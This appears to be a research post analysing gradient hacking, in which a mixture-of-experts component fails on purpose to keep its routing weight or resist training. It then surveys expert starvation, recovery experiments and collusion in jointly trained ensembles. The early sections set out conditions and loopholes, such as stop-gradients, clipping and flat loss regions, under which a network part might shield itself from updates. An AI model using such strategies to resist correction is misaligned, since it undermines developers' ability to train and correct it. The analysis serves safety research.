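Averaging the outputs makes the requirement stricter. If the good component has weight *w* and is exactly right, and the worse one is off by δ, the blend is off by (1 − *w*)δ, so its squared error falls with the square of the worse component's weight. If that weight drops from 50% to 1%, the worse component would have to raise its own squared error at least 2,500-fold to keep the total from falling, compared with 50-fold in the toy model. A bounded output would quickly make this impossible. If the good component is only approximately right, both components' errors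 can matter, and the toy model doesn't cover how they might offset each other.

### Sensing the weight

The same commenter objected that changing the weights should not change a component's loss. An ordinary component produces the same outputs for the same batch, whatever the weights are. Its *f* is constant, *f*′ is zero, and the derivative is −*f*, so the weight goes to the better model. The toy result requires the component to somehow respond to its weight.

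Knowing its weight would not be enough to protect a component, because backpropagation counts a dependence only if it runs through the computation that produced the loss. A component that learned its weight from a text about the training run, or from a record of earlier steps, could fail more as its weight fell. But a small change in the current weight would not alter that text or record, so the gradient would contain no *f*′ term. At equal weights the gradient would be −0.25 instead of +0.05. The missing term was the only one that favoured the component, so failing on purpose would speed up its removal.

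The signal must also be accurate. At equal weights the two terms in the derivative are 0.30 and 0.25, which leaves some margin for error. At a weight of 1% they are 15 and 14.95, so the derivative's sign would flip if the component's response were half a percent less steep than intended.

An ordinary router doesn't give an expert its coefficient, but the expert receives the same input *x* as the router, so it could contain a copy of the router's calculation and estimate the coefficient from *x*. The copy doesn't change when training changes the router's matrix, so the matrix still gets only the ordinary gradient. The expert could still affect its coefficient through *x*. If it failed whenever its estimate was low, training would push earlier layers toward vectors that give a higher estimate, and if the copy were accurate, those vectors would also raise the actual coefficient.

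The toy model's author worried that "data spills easily" and that training might find some odd way to let the mixture weights, or something correlated with them, into the model, but did not expect engineers to supply them directly. A commenter suggested that a recurrent network, which applies the same parameters repeatedly, could plausibly learn to output a weighted sum of its own parameters if developers trained an extra output to do so, and expected this to be harder without recurrence. Neither described a network that had done this.

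Some ways of setting the weights don't need a differentiable path. If a developer tries several values of *w* and keeps the one with the lowest loss, the losses reflect how the component responds to each value. Another commenter wondered whether reinforcement learning, which trains a system on the rewards its actions bring, would let a component steer the system into situations where its rival does poorly. The missing derivative would no longer be an obstacle, but the component would still need information about its weight or about which situations those are.

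### Training the rule itself

The toy model freezes both components and trains only the weight. In a jointly trained network, gradient descent also changes the parameters that implement *f* so that the component fails less.

The same formula gives the size of this effect. Keep the component's basic loss *e* fixed at 0.1 and let training adjust *s*, which sets how strongly the component penalizes a loss of its weight. Since *L* = *e* + *sw*, the gradient with respect to *w* is *s*, and the gradient with respect to *s* is *w*. At equal weights these gradients are 0.05 and 0.5, so training reduces *s* ten times as fast as it reduces *w*. If both change in small steps at the same learning rate, *w* falls only from 0.5 to 0.4975 by the time *s* reaches zero. After that, *s* turns negative and the good model gains weight. The process can continue until *s* = −0.1, where *f* is 0.1 and the component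 performs as well as it can at every weight.

Starting from equal weights, the component could take over in this model only if training changed its rule at most a hundredth as fast as it changed the mixture weight. A small weight wouldn't protect the rule from training either. At a weight of 1%, the mixture scales the component's gradient down by a factor of 100, but the huge failures the rule requires make the component's loss 99 times as sensitive to *s*, so the two effects almost cancel.

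The component does much better if it already dominates. When *w* is close to zero, it rarely has to fail, so the rule gets little gradient. With *s* at 0.05 and equal learning rates, a component that starts with more than 95% of the weight can keep it. This treats *w* as a free number that can reach zero. Softmax weights never reach zero, so with them the rule would continue to erode, though slowly. The strategy protects the component's weight but not its objective, because the gradient on *e* is 1 throughout. If training can alter the component's basic behaviour at all, it corrects that behaviour at full strength.

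The toy model's author agreed that training would normally change the component's parameters too, and had a hunch that it might push a component already close to a successful *f* somewhat toward it. The calculation doesn't support the hunch. Whatever the shape of *f*, the gradient at its current value is 1 − *w*, which is positive, so the direct pressure is always toward failing less. A rule could strengthen only as a side effect, if the parameters behind it also did something that reduced the loss.

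### A later layer that reads the mix

The most realistic version of the toy model has two layers. A component in the later layer receives the blended output of an earlier mixture. The path from the earlier router's scores through the blend to this component is differentiable, so the component could penalise changes in the earlier mix.

Suppose the earlier layer has two experts, A and B, and A always writes 1 in one coordinate of its output where B writes 0. After blending, that coordinate equals A's coefficient. A later component could read it and add an error that grows as the value falls. Backpropagation would carry the resulting gradient back to the earlier router and raise A's score, even if B were the better expert.

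Leo Gao's *Towards Deconfusing Gradient Hacking* (2021) offers a way to describe this arrangement. The whole network's loss landscape, meaning the loss as a function of all its parameters, is fixed, and no part of the network can reshape it. But if the later component's parameters are held constant, the loss as a function of the remaining parameters does depend on that component. Gao calls this a partial loss landscape. The later component then acts as part of the loss function for the earlier layer. However, training also changes the later component's parameters, moving them in whatever direction makes the enforced objective easier to satisfy.

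*Gradient hacking is extremely difficult* (2023), a post from the AI safety company Conjecture, describes the many ways training can undo such an arrangement. If one part of a network makes another part produce bad outputs, gradient descent simultaneously changes the first part's internal workings, its inputs, its connections to the second part, the second part's internal workings and the second part's effect on the loss.

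Altering the inputs would be especially easy in the example. The penalty falls if the marked coordinate rises, and B can raise it by writing 1 there too. At equal weights, the gradient on B's entry in that coordinate is twice as large as the gradient on A's score. Once B also writes 1, the coordinate stays at 1 whatever the mix, and the penalty disappears without A having gained much. A more robust marker would have to be one that B could not imitate without also becoming like A.

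Even if the arrangement worked, it would protect the earlier expert's weight but not the weight of the later component that enforces it. A router in the later component's own layer sets that weight. A commenter on the toy model raised a similar problem for any later layer that monitors the parameters below it, since training could change the monitoring layer without triggering its check. The two components would benefit only if they belonged to one larger structure spread across layers and something else protected the upper part of that structure.

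### Check and fail

The toy model is a special case of the wider idea that a network could deter changes to its objective by failing when they occur. Hubinger argued in *Gradient hacking* that a model would only need to create a "ridge in the loss landscape" that pushes the gradient in the right direction, without having to move the minima of the loss. He gave the example of a model that checks its objective and fails badly if it has changed, but according to *Extremely naive gradient hacking doesn't work* (2022), he said in a November 2022 email that he no longer endorsed this example.

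That post objects that the strategy conflicts with the definition of a derivative. If the loss is smooth and a tiny increase in a parameter raises it, an equal decrease lowers it by the same amount to first order, so a model can't make both directions worse to first order. The parameter stays where it is only if the derivative of the loss with respect to it is zero, and a catastrophic failure that begins some distance away doesn't affect the derivative at the parameter's current value.

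This rules out a sharp ridge right beside the current setting, but the strategy could still take the form of a smooth dip, where the loss rises gently on both sides and the derivative at the bottom is zero. Let θ be a parameter that encodes the objective and θ₀ a stored copy that the check compares it with, and suppose the training loss pushes θ upward with constant strength *a*. A penalty of *k*(θ − θ₀)²/2 stops θ once it has moved *a*/*k* from the copy, a tiny distance if *k* is large.

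But the penalty pulls on the copy as hard as it pulls on θ. If training can change both equally easily, they move together at half the original speed, so the check only halves the drift. If the copy responds to training only a hundredth as readily as θ, the drift falls to about 1% of its original speed, which could be slow enough for the strategy to last a training run. As with the mixture weights, the strategy works only if the parameters behind it are unusually hard to change.

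Ngo reached a related conclusion less formally in *Thoughts on gradient hacking* (2021). Suppose training increases some trait because it improves the score, and the agent wants to prevent this. If the agent fails abruptly once the trait crosses a threshold, gradient descent keeps increasing the trait until it crosses the threshold, then pushes it back, and the cycle repeats. If the agent instead becomes gradually more *likely* to fail, nothing stops the increase before the first actual failure, because a reinforcement learning algorithm uses the rewards it receives, not the expected ones. If the agent fails by gradually larger amounts, the trait can settle at a stable level, but the agent has to keep failing slightly to hold it there. In every case, the failures create pressure either to weaken the agent's commitment to failing or to damage its ability to notice changes in the trait.

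The toy model's rule is the gradual version, with the mixture weight as the trait. It has the same weakness Ngo identified, which is that the threat to fail works only while the component is already failing to some degree.

Hubinger replied that he was mainly worried about a deceptive model with perfect loss. The loss would then put no pressure on the trait, so the model would only have to resist random drift, and he thought gradual failure would work for that. Ngo doubted that perfect loss was relevant to systems trained on tasks as complex as the real world. In a mixture, perfect loss again leaves no error for the weights to shield, although the component might still act to keep its place against a rival that does equally well.

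A commenter under Ngo's post proposed protecting the failing mechanism through redundancy. If two separate pieces of logic each cause failure, changing only one makes no difference, so neither should receive much gradient. The obvious reply, also on Ngo's page, is that training can still change the shared activation that triggers both. In a separate exchange, another participant showed that two copies cannot protect each other completely if the network combines them smoothly. If changing either copy alone never affects the output while they agree, then changing both together doesn't affect it either, so the pair has no influence on the output.

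This argument doesn't apply to a signal that jumps between fixed levels, because its derivative is zero almost everywhere. Such a signal would protect the parameters that produce it, but it would also remove the gradient path from the mixture weight to the component's failure, and the toy strategy backfires without that path.

### Attempts to build one

Members of the EleutherAI research group ran into the same conflict when they tried to build a gradient hacker by hand. Their design had an honest subnetwork that performed the task, a malicious one that pursued another objective, and a mechanism that spoiled the honest output unless the malicious subnetwork did well. This mechanism had to resist updates to its own parameters while still passing gradients to the malicious subnetwork. Blocking gradients would protect the mechanism's parameters but would also stop the gradients from reaching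 the malicious subnetwork.

The closest solution they found relied on a fixed piece of architecture. An attention layer compares vectors called queries and keys to decide how much of a third vector, the value, to pass on. If the layer first scaled queries and keys to the same length, it could compare the malicious subnetwork's prediction with its target and pass on the honest output only when the prediction matched the target. Training can't remove this hard-coded comparison, though it could still change its inputs. Standard attention layers don't do this scaling reliably, and the group produced no working example.

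Gao, who wrote up those attempts, later concluded that keeping the enforcing part stable was a fundamental problem that cleverer tricks would not solve. A gradient hacker must sit at a local minimum of the training loss that also suits its own objective, exploit a weakness that keeps the optimiser from converging, or influence the training data to change the loss.

The dominant component in the toy model stays at a loss of 0.1 only if training can't improve its basic behaviour. It would then resemble a model stuck in a local minimum. Gao's illustration of that case uses the same losses, with one minimum at 0.0 and another at 0.1, where the model behaves dangerously 1% of the time. Gao thought it unlikely that large networks would get stuck at such poor minima, but noted that developers often stop training large models before they converge, in which case a slow enough decline could look like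 stability.

LessWrong's topic page *Gradient hacking* lists a challenge to construct a gradient hacker, which Larsen and Kwa posted in 2023. *Genes did misalignment first* (2025) still described gradient hacking as theoretically possible, and compared it with meiotic drive, in which a gene biases its own transmission to the next generation. A driving gene gains representation much as an expert in a mixture might gain weight. But the analogy is weaker where it matters most, because backpropagation calculates how every parameter it can reach should change, and natural selection does no such calculation for the parts of an organism.

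### Cases that favour a strategic component

The failed attempts concern networks that must resist gradient descent more or less permanently. *Gradient hacking: definitions and examples* argues that a model may need to do much less. At a saddle point, where the loss curves up in some directions and down in others, a small push can determine the direction of training for a long time afterwards. A model near a local optimum might likewise steer toward or away from it. The post also suggests that a decision driven by high-level reasoning could be robust, so that training changes the parameters it is meant to change well before removing the decision itself.

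Early in a mixture's training, a small lead for one expert can grow into routing collapse. A strategic component might therefore need its advantage only briefly, because the other experts would then fall behind simply from receiving too little training. But experts at that stage are nearly random, and the reasoning needed to make a decision robust develops much later, when routing is usually harder to shift. The strategy would be more plausible during fine-tuning or when new experts are added to a trained model.

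Robust reasoning is also the best candidate for the slow-changing rule that the calculations require. A general habit of acting on one's goals could be spread over many parameters that the network needs for other tasks, so training couldn't remove it without raising the loss on those tasks. But this argument concerns a whole model's cognition. One expert in one layer performs only part of the computation, and nobody has shown that it could contain such reasoning.

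The post gives further examples that depend on small departures from the standard picture of training: an agent that leaves itself notes, a model that has information about the order of its training data or the step size, or one that exploits rounding errors. A model that has the step size, for instance, could calculate how far the next update would move it, which it couldn't do from the gradient alone.

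### Whether a connected component can shield itself

A Conjecture post makes the strongest general claim against this argument, that no part of a network can shield itself from gradient updates if a differentiable path connects it to the loss. Its author spent a reasonable amount of time trying to construct toy gradient hackers by hand, without success, and acknowledged that the failure might reflect a lack of creativity.

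The argument depends on how gradient descent works. Gradient descent updates every parameter at once, each according to its own effect on the loss, in the direction of steepest descent. The update doesn't take past or future losses into account, so a component can't keep its weight now by making a lower loss possible later. The update also uses only the slope at the current point, so a component can't prevent a change by failing badly further along that path. Gradient descent will move to the point where the loss is high and then change the parameters responsible. Genetic algorithms, which accept any change that improves the overall result, leave more room for one part to benefit at another's expense.

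Conjecture is right that a component connected to the loss cannot block its own updates, but those updates may be small. A component with a mixing coefficient of 0.001 receives only a thousandth of the error signal, though its influence on the output is equally small. The claim also covers only training on data that the model cannot influence. Conjecture accepts that a gradient hacker would have another way to influence its training where outputs affect later training data, as in reinforcement learning.

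The post acknowledges several exceptions even for ordinary training. One is gradient clipping, which developers usually use to limit the size of an update. A component with very large parameters might need many clipped steps before its behaviour changed. In a mixture, this would help the component most if clipping applied to each component separately. If a developer instead scales down the whole gradient whenever it is too large, clipping slows the router and the other experts in the same proportion, so the component gains little relative to them.

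Because updates are averaged over a batch of examples, a component could also raise the loss on some examples and lower it on others so that its updates cancel. Conjecture considers this the hardest exception to detect, but like accidental cancellation, it is unlikely to last in a large component.

A poorly conditioned loss is very steep in some directions and almost flat in others, so plain gradient descent hardly moves along the flat ones. Conjecture thinks a gradient hacker could last an entire training run in such a region. This fits the calculations above, in which the strategy survives only if its parameters change far more slowly than the weight it defends. Optimisers that rescale steps according to the loss's curvature reduce this protection, and developers can look for these regions by estimating the curvature.

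The last exception covers stop-gradients, where developers deliberately block backpropagation, and steps that have no useful derivative. Conjecture expects gradient hackers, if any exist, to form around these points, and notes that developers know in advance where the points are. Top-*k* routing introduces a step with no useful derivative where a mixture sets its weights. When a small change in a score replaces one expert with another, the loss can jump, but the gradient on either side doesn't reflect the jump. If an expert failed catastrophically only just before losing its place in the top *k*, the failure wouldn't affect the gradient that was about to remove it. To affect that gradient, its failures would have to begin early enough to change the slope while the router was still selecting it.

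## Starvation in trained mixtures of experts

Experts can stop learning even when no rival fails on purpose, as one does in the toy model. In an ordinary mixture, a small difference in weight changes how much each expert learns in one step, and what they learn changes their weights in the next. Over thousands of steps, this loop can starve most of the experts, even though none of them responds to its own weight.

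### How an early lead grows

Hua and colleagues attribute this loop to three factors: relative performance, amplification by the current weight, and exclusion by top-k routing. They derive these factors from the router's gradient, not from a training run. Relative performance means that the router shifts toward an expert on tokens where that expert lowers the loss more than the average active expert does. The router stores a vector for each expert and scores a token by how well the token's vector matches it, so doing well on one token also raises the expert's score on similar tokens. A chance advantage on the first few batches can therefore spread to many later inputs.

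The loop can start without top-k exclusion, though exclusion makes it stronger. In *Learning Factored Representations in a Deep Mixture of Experts*, Eigen, Ranzato and Sutskever (2013) trained networks in which every expert ran on every input. With plain gradient descent, the experts that did best on the first few examples came to dominate the others. To prevent this, the researchers kept a running total of the weight each expert had received. They set an expert's coefficient to zero for an example whenever its total exceeded the average by more than a fixed margin. Later they removed this constraint and continued training.

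One of the paper's networks had two mixture layers of four experts each and classified handwritten digits that appeared at different positions in the image. The network used all the experts. The first layer divided the images by the digit's position and the second by which digit it was. The paper describes the loop but gives no measurements of the collapsed networks. Still, the success of a temporary cap suggests that the loop is most dangerous early on, when the experts differ only by chance. Once they have learned different things, each performs better than the others on some inputs, which tends to keep the work divided.

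### How uneven an unbalanced mixture becomes

Shazeer and colleagues measured the imbalance by training the same language model several times with load-balancing penalties of different strengths. The penalty increases the loss when experts are used unequally. The mixture layer had 256 experts and ran four per token.

| | No balancing | Weak balancing | Stronger balancing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Load on the busiest expert, relative to the average | 17.80 | 1.37 | 1.14 |
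| Spread of the loads (standard deviation divided by mean) | 3.01 | 0.11 | 0.05 |
| Perplexity on test data (lower is better) | 39.8 | 35.7 | 35.6 |

The average expert runs on 4 of every 256 tokens, or 1.6%, but without balancing the busiest one ran on about 28%. A spread of 3.01 is what would result if about 25 experts shared all the work equally and the other 231 did nothing. A router that always chose the same four experts would give a spread of 7.9, so this collapse was severe but far from complete. The experts' loads were roughly equal at first, because the router's matrix began at zero and random noise decided the early choices.

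The unbalanced model did no better than a balanced one with only 32 experts, which had a perplexity of 39.7. Both clearly beat a model with four always-active experts, which had a perplexity of 45.0. This fits the estimate of about 25 working experts, though perplexity doesn't measure how many experts had learned something useful. Many of the idle experts here could have contributed, unlike those in the 1991 vowel mixtures, which were probably surplus. Even the weakest penalty recovered almost all of the lost performance.

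### When experts divide the work

An expert's early lead doesn't have to spread to every input. In *Towards Understanding Mixture of Experts in Deep Learning*, Chen, Deng and colleagues (2022) asked why experts that start out alike specialise. They constructed data in which each example belongs to one of several clusters and consists of patches. One patch identifies the cluster, another carries the label in a form specific to that cluster, a third is a distractor that looks like a label patch from a different cluster, and the rest are noise.

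If the distractor is as strong as the real signal, a network that scores each patch separately and adds up the scores can't classify more than 87.5% of examples correctly. It can't use the cluster patch to tell which of the other two patches holds the real signal. Averaging several such networks doesn't help, because the average has the same form. A mixture can solve the problem if the router uses the cluster patch to send each cluster to an expert that has learned only that cluster's labels. Chen and colleagues prove that gradient descent finds such a solution, with nearly 100% accuracy. They also prove that each expert specialises in at least one cluster, which depends on the expert's random initial parameters.

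In this solution, an expert is starved only on the clusters that other experts handle. The same loop operates separately within each cluster. The experts apply a cubic function to their inputs, so a filter that matches a feature twice as well as another receives four times the gradient along that feature. A chance advantage on one cluster therefore grows there. Linear experts lack this effect. In a simulation with four clusters and four experts, a mixture of linear experts could have represented the right answer, but neither its router nor its experts separated properly.

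The proof also depends on two features of the training procedure that weaken the loop between experts. Random noise in the router's scores gives every expert some examples early on. More importantly, the procedure rescales each expert's gradient to the same length, so any expert with a non-zero gradient moves as far per step as the busiest one. Chen and colleagues present this as a simpler version of Adam, an optimiser that also evens out step sizes. But the rescaling stops favoured experts from training faster, so the theorem describes conditions under which a mixture avoids collapse and doesn't show that mixtures usually meet them.

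Xu and colleagues found a partial division of labour between experts in real text. They trained a small language model with six experts on news articles from four categories and counted the experts that were the favourite for at least one category. The average over ten runs was 2.8, and load balancing raised it to 3.7. A mixture can therefore concentrate its weight on few experts for each kind of input while spreading its total load over several, so total loads may not reveal starvation on particular inputs.

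### Training the router and experts together

To study the loop mathematically, Xu and colleagues use a simplified mixture in which every input has the same target and training can move each expert's output *f<sub>i</sub>* freely. Write *d* for the blended output *y* minus the target. The router's scores and the experts' outputs then change over training time at the rates

$$\frac{dh_i}{dt} = -\,g_i\; d\cdot(f_i - y), \qquad \frac{df_i}{dt} = -\,\eta\, g_i\, d$$

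Here η is the experts' learning rate divided by the router's. The left equation is the usual score gradient. In the right equation, every expert moves in the same direction at a speed proportional to its weight.

The ratio η largely decides whether a small lead turns into a collapse. Take two experts with equal weights, outputs of 0.1 and 0, and a target of 1. Solving the equations until the blend reaches the target gives:

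| Ratio η | Final weights | Change in expert 1's output | Change in expert 2's output |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.53 and 0.47 | 0.97 | 0.92 |
| 0.1 | 0.82 and 0.18 | 1.00 | 0.57 |
| 0.01 | 0.99 and 0.01 | 0.91 | 0.13 |

When the experts learn as fast as the router, both come close to the target before the router strongly favours either one. When they learn a hundred times more slowly, the router first settles on expert 1, which then receives nearly all the later training, and expert 2 stays close to where it started. The favoured expert changes most in every row.

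When η = 0, the experts are fixed, and the best blend may exclude some of them. Suppose three experts output the points (0, 0), (1, 0) and (0, 1), and the target is (0.35, −0.20). The blend can reach any point in the triangle between them, and the closest point to the target is (0.35, 0), on the edge between the first two experts. The third expert can only pull the blend away from the target. Because the experts can't improve, its weight should fall toward zero. Xu and colleagues prove that it does so once the loss drops below the lowest level at which training could stall on a worse blend. When they simulated this triangle from 600 random starting weights, the router settled on the correct edge in 578 cases and had not done so by the end of the simulation in the other 22.

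If the experts learn slowly, the weights for a while follow almost the same path as in a permanent collapse, so a temporary collapse can look just like a permanent one. But Xu and colleagues also prove that for any η above zero, every weight ends at a positive value. As the experts reduce the error, the router's updates shrink, and the scores stop changing before any weight reaches zero.

This rules out complete collapse in the model, but a starved expert may still end up with too small a share to be useful. For the triangle with equal starting weights and η = 0.1, the guaranteed minimum weight is about 3 × 10<sup>−37</sup>, though the real limit may be far higher. In the two-expert example with η = 0.01, expert 2 settles at about 1% because no error remains to change the router. The theorem covers only mixtures in which every expert runs, since top-k routing sets small weights to exactly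 zero.

### How a suppressed expert regains weight

A starved expert can recover if the error starts to favour it again, for example because the data change. If *x* is its weight, Xu and colleagues show that it grows at the rate

$$\frac{dx}{dt} = x\,(1-x)^2\,\Gamma$$

where Γ measures how strongly the current gradients favour recovery. The factor *x* makes any recovery slow at first. Γ has two parts. One is the suppressed expert's own advantage over the rest, and it shrinks in proportion to *x*. The other depends only on the rest: if the experts with the largest weights are also the worst, their scores fall, and the suppressed expert gains a share without having to be better than average.

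The recovery time depends on which part dominates. If Γ stays roughly constant, the time grows only with the logarithm of 1/*x*, so an expert that starts at 0.0001% takes less than twice as long to reach 5% as one that starts at 0.01%. If Γ shrinks in proportion to *x*, the first expert takes about 100 times as long as the second. When the advantage is steady, a mixture of two experts always recovers in the slower way, because there is only one rival and so no differences among rivals to speed up recovery.

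Xu and colleagues then tested recovery in a language model with six layers and eight experts per layer, two of which ran for each token. They used no balancing loss or router noise. After 29,950 training steps, in each middle layer they chose an expert that held at least 5% of the average routing weight and suppressed it for 1,024 steps. They then released it, set its average weight to a chosen starting value, and counted it as recovered if that average was at least 5% at two consecutive checks, 64 steps apart.

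| Average weight on release | Recovered within 1,024 steps | Recovered when experts had a capacity limit |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5% | 10.9% | 12.5% |
| 1% | 23.4% | 21.9% |
| 2% | 57.8% | 46.9% |
| 4% | 85.9% | 81.3% |

A capacity limit, which caps how many tokens an expert can process, caused the model to drop about 35% of the assignments but changed the pattern little. Experts recovered less often the more deeply they had been suppressed, as the equation predicts, though some recovered even from a share of 0.5%. Few rose far above the 5% threshold for recovery. With a threshold of 8%, only 6.6% of the experts in the runs without a capacity limit counted as recovered, and an equal split would have given each expert 12.5%. The window after release was only about 3% of the length of the earlier training, so many of the others might have recovered later.

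To find out what drives recovery, they repeated the runs but, for one class of articles, replaced the router gradients of the suppressed expert and a heavily used one with the average of the two. This removed the router's signal about which expert did better on that class. The average time to recovery, counting unrecovered experts as 1,024 steps, rose from 796 to 840 steps (95% confidence interval for the difference: 31 to 58), and the share of experts that recovered fell from 44.5% to 35.9%. The signal therefore helped experts recover, but most recoveries happened without it.

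Xu and colleagues suppressed these experts after nearly 30,000 training steps, by which point the experts were already useful. An expert starved from the beginning would be much less useful when the router selected it again.

### Dead experts that came back

*E = T · H/(O+B)* (Zhang, 2026), a preprint on image classifiers, reports recovery from more serious starvation. Zhang trained a 16-expert mixture on TinyImageNet-200, a set of small images in 200 classes, and counted an expert as dead if it handled less than 1% of the test inputs. The number of dead experts rose from 4 at the start to 12 at epoch 10 (an epoch is one pass through the training data), then fell to 8 by epoch 20 and 4 by epoch 80.

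Zhang credits the balancing loss, which made the router send inputs to idle experts again. Those experts then received a task gradient and improved, and the router began to choose them for their performance. In a separate set of experiments under six conditions, Zhang reports that the count stayed at 12 for 80 epochs without the balancing loss. With it, experts revived whichever of four other mechanisms Zhang removed. Zhang therefore calls balancing the only essential cause.

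The fall from 12 to 4 overstates how many starved experts revived. Zhang's standard procedure routes inputs at random for the first 15 epochs, so the peak at epoch 10 came while every expert was still receiving training inputs. Those experts looked dead only when the learned router assigned the test inputs. After the random phase, the number of dead experts fell from 8 to 4, a net revival of four. A run on another image set, CIFAR-100, is better evidence because it left out the random phase. In that run, the number of dead experts peaked at nine and reached zero by epoch 60.

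The preprint is also inconsistent about balancing. The formula in its title is meant to predict expert survival and has the strength of the balancing loss (*B*) in the denominator, so stronger balancing should make dead experts more likely. In one comparison on CIFAR-10, raising that strength from 0.40 to 0.85 coincided with two dead experts instead of none. Zhang claims that an *E* of at least 0.5 guarantees no dead experts, but the TinyImageNet run had an *E* of 0.545 and seven dead experts at its midpoint. For one group of runs, one table lists three or four dead experts per run at the end, while another lists none.

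A few clear recoveries in Zhang's small study are enough to show that dead experts are not always permanently lost. This is unsurprising, since a rule that sends inputs to an idle expert gives it the gradient it was missing. But the study is too weak to establish how often experts revive or what revival requires. It has a single author and at most 32 experts per model, and it reports no repeats of the main TinyImageNet run. When Zhang doubled the number of experts to 32 with the same balancing loss, 25 were dead at epoch 40.

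A further experiment by Xu and colleagues also seems to conflict with the claim that only balancing can revive experts. They released suppressed experts in a model without a balancing loss, without resetting the experts' weights, and 24 of 32 recovered. The two results may still be compatible, because the suppressed experts had previously been useful, whereas dead experts in an image classifier may have learned little. Balancing could be essential for experts that the router would not learn to select from the task loss alone.

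### Which experts training changed most

None of these studies reports how far each expert's parameters moved, but the equations and usage figures suggest that the favoured experts changed most. In the unbalanced model with 256 experts, the busiest expert received gradients from about 18 times as many tokens as the average one. Optimisers such as Adam can narrow the gap in step size, but training still changes the favoured expert.

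A favoured expert's parameters may eventually change less, probably because the expert fits its inputs and has little error left rather than because of shielding. To test for shielding, a researcher would have to track an expert's weight, parameter changes and errors on the same inputs.

Usage figures are even weaker evidence of intent, because a strategic component that starved its rivals might produce loads much like those in the unbalanced model.

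The starved experts come closer to being protected, if they later return to use. At the learning rate that Xu and colleagues used, weight decay would have shrunk the parameters of an expert that received no gradient during the 1,024 steps of suppression by only about 0.2%, so the expert could return with its earlier behaviour largely intact. However, their experiment had no balancing rule to force the router to bring an expert back, and an expert whose behaviour the loss penalised would have had little chance of regaining weight. A balancing loss sends inputs to idle experts however badly they perform. It could therefore return a bad expert to use, but each input also brings a gradient that corrects the expert.

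## Jointly trained ensembles and outputs that scale their own gradient

Starvation can also happen in networks without a router. Members of an ensemble can't starve each other when they are trained separately, but they can when they are trained jointly, because joint training applies a single loss to their average prediction.

### Members whose errors cancel

Take *M* equally weighted members with outputs $f_j$, average $\bar f$ and target *t*. The squared error of the average splits into two parts:

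$$(\bar f - t)^2 = \frac{1}{M}\sum_j (f_j - t)^2 \;-\; \frac{1}{M}\sum_j (f_j - \bar f)^2$$

The first term on the right is the members' average individual loss, which separate training minimises. The second term, usually called diversity, measures how far the members spread around their average. Joint training minimises the whole expression, which is what a developer cares about when using the ensemble, so one would expect joint training to work better.

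Jeffares, Crabbé and colleagues (2023) found the opposite in *Joint Training of Deep Ensembles Fails Due to Learner Collusion*. They trained ensembles of three to ten image classifiers on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, and tested the averaged predictions. Separate training gave higher accuracy than joint training for all eight architectures. The smallest gap was 73.1% against 68.9%, and the largest was 56.3% against 42.7%.

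They attribute the failure to what they call learner collusion, in which members shift their predictions in opposite directions so that the shifts cancel in the average. To look for it, they trained ensembles of 5 to 20 small networks on four regression datasets, with a loss that mixes the individual and joint objectives. The individual loss's share of the mix is λ, so λ = 1 is separate training and λ = 0 is joint training.

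Diversity stayed fairly low for most values of λ but rose sharply when λ was near zero, often to well above the squared error of the ensemble's own prediction. Much of it consisted of constant offsets. About half of the diversity in the jointly trained ensembles typically disappeared when Jeffares and colleagues subtracted from each member its average deviation from the ensemble, which leaves the ensemble's predictions unchanged. Removing a random 20% to 60% of the members also raised the error far more after joint training than after separate training, because some of the remaining members had depended on the removed ones to offset their errors.

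The members need no coordination to end up like this. For a target of 10, the joint loss is zero whether two members output 12 and 8 or 20 and 0. The wider spread raises the average individual loss from 4 to 100, but it raises diversity by the same amount. Joint training therefore doesn't reward the wider spread, but it doesn't pull the members back either, so differences that arise by chance can persist and grow. With the mixed loss, the gradient at a member's output is

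$$\frac{2}{M}\Big[\lambda\,(f_j - t) + (1-\lambda)(\bar f - t)\Big]$$

When the errors cancel, the second term is zero, and each member receives λ times the correction it would get under separate training. Even a small λ eventually brings free outputs back to the target, which fits the sudden rise in diversity close to λ = 0.

Jeffares and colleagues argue that collusion harms the ensemble because offsets that cancel on the training data may not cancel on new data. On two other image datasets, joint training produced a larger gap between training and test loss. Constant offsets can't be the cause, since they cancel on every input. The harm would have to come from offsets that vary with the input, or from losing the useful differences between separately trained members. On one of the four regression datasets, test error hardly changed despite the very high diversity.

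A more recent experiment casts doubt on the explanation. In *Logit Averaging During Training Sets a New State of the Art*, Özdogan, Bronstein and colleagues (2026) trained a network to identify speech sounds from magnetic recordings of brain activity. The network processed each recording in a group of the same sound separately, and they applied the loss to the average of its scores. With groups of 100 recordings, it reached a balanced accuracy of 64.1%, compared with 56.5% when they averaged the recordings first and 11.3% when they trained on single recordings and averaged the predicted probabilities afterwards. Training on the average gave the best result in six of seven settings. It also made the predictions for single recordings more extreme and less well calibrated. This resembles the spread in jointly trained ensembles, but here the spread carried over to new data.

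Özdogan and colleagues also point out algebraically that diversity is no "free lunch", because at a fixed joint prediction any increase in diversity raises individual loss by the same amount. This weakens the claim that the joint loss encourages members to inflate their diversity, but it doesn't rule out drift, which only requires that the joint loss stay the same as members change. The experiment is also a weak test of collusion between members, because the same parameters processed every recording. A constant offset in that network would have the same sign for every recording and couldn't cancel.

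### Confidently wrong members

When members' errors cancel, the joint loss stays low, so training doesn't correct them. Averaging probabilities can be worse, because some members can receive almost no gradient even while the joint loss stays high. This is because a confidently wrong member has a posterior share close to zero.

Lin, Frazier and colleagues (2026), in *Improving the Optimisation Landscape for Particle Mixtures*, call this responsibility starvation and found signs of it in language models. They jointly trained eight adapters on a frozen model, always weighting the adapters' predictions equally. They then tested the Llama 3.2-3B ensemble on 10,042 questions that ask for the most plausible continuation of a text. One member had a share below 0.01 on 75% of the questions, whereas an equal share would be 0.125. These shares were measured after training, so they are only indirect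 evidence of how much gradient the member received during training.

The problem is most severe when each member has settled on one answer. Suppose a question has four possible answers, and each of eight members scores its chosen answer 10 points above the rest, but only one member is right. The gradient on a wrong member's scores, summed in absolute value over the four answers, is about 0.00009. Lin and colleagues prove that this gradient shrinks toward zero as the members become more certain, as long as at least one is right.

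Their remedy, which they call the bridge, adds back some of the individual loss. For averaged probabilities, this is the same mixed objective that Jeffares and colleagues used. With λ = 0.1 and eight members, no member's effective share can fall below 0.0125, and the gradient on a wrong member in the example rises to about 0.025. In experiments with four language models and eight sets of reasoning questions, a small λ lowered the joint loss on new data for every model, and substantially for three. Starvation was milder in more capable models, as expected, because a member that starts out giving the right answer a reasonable probability keeps a reasonable share.

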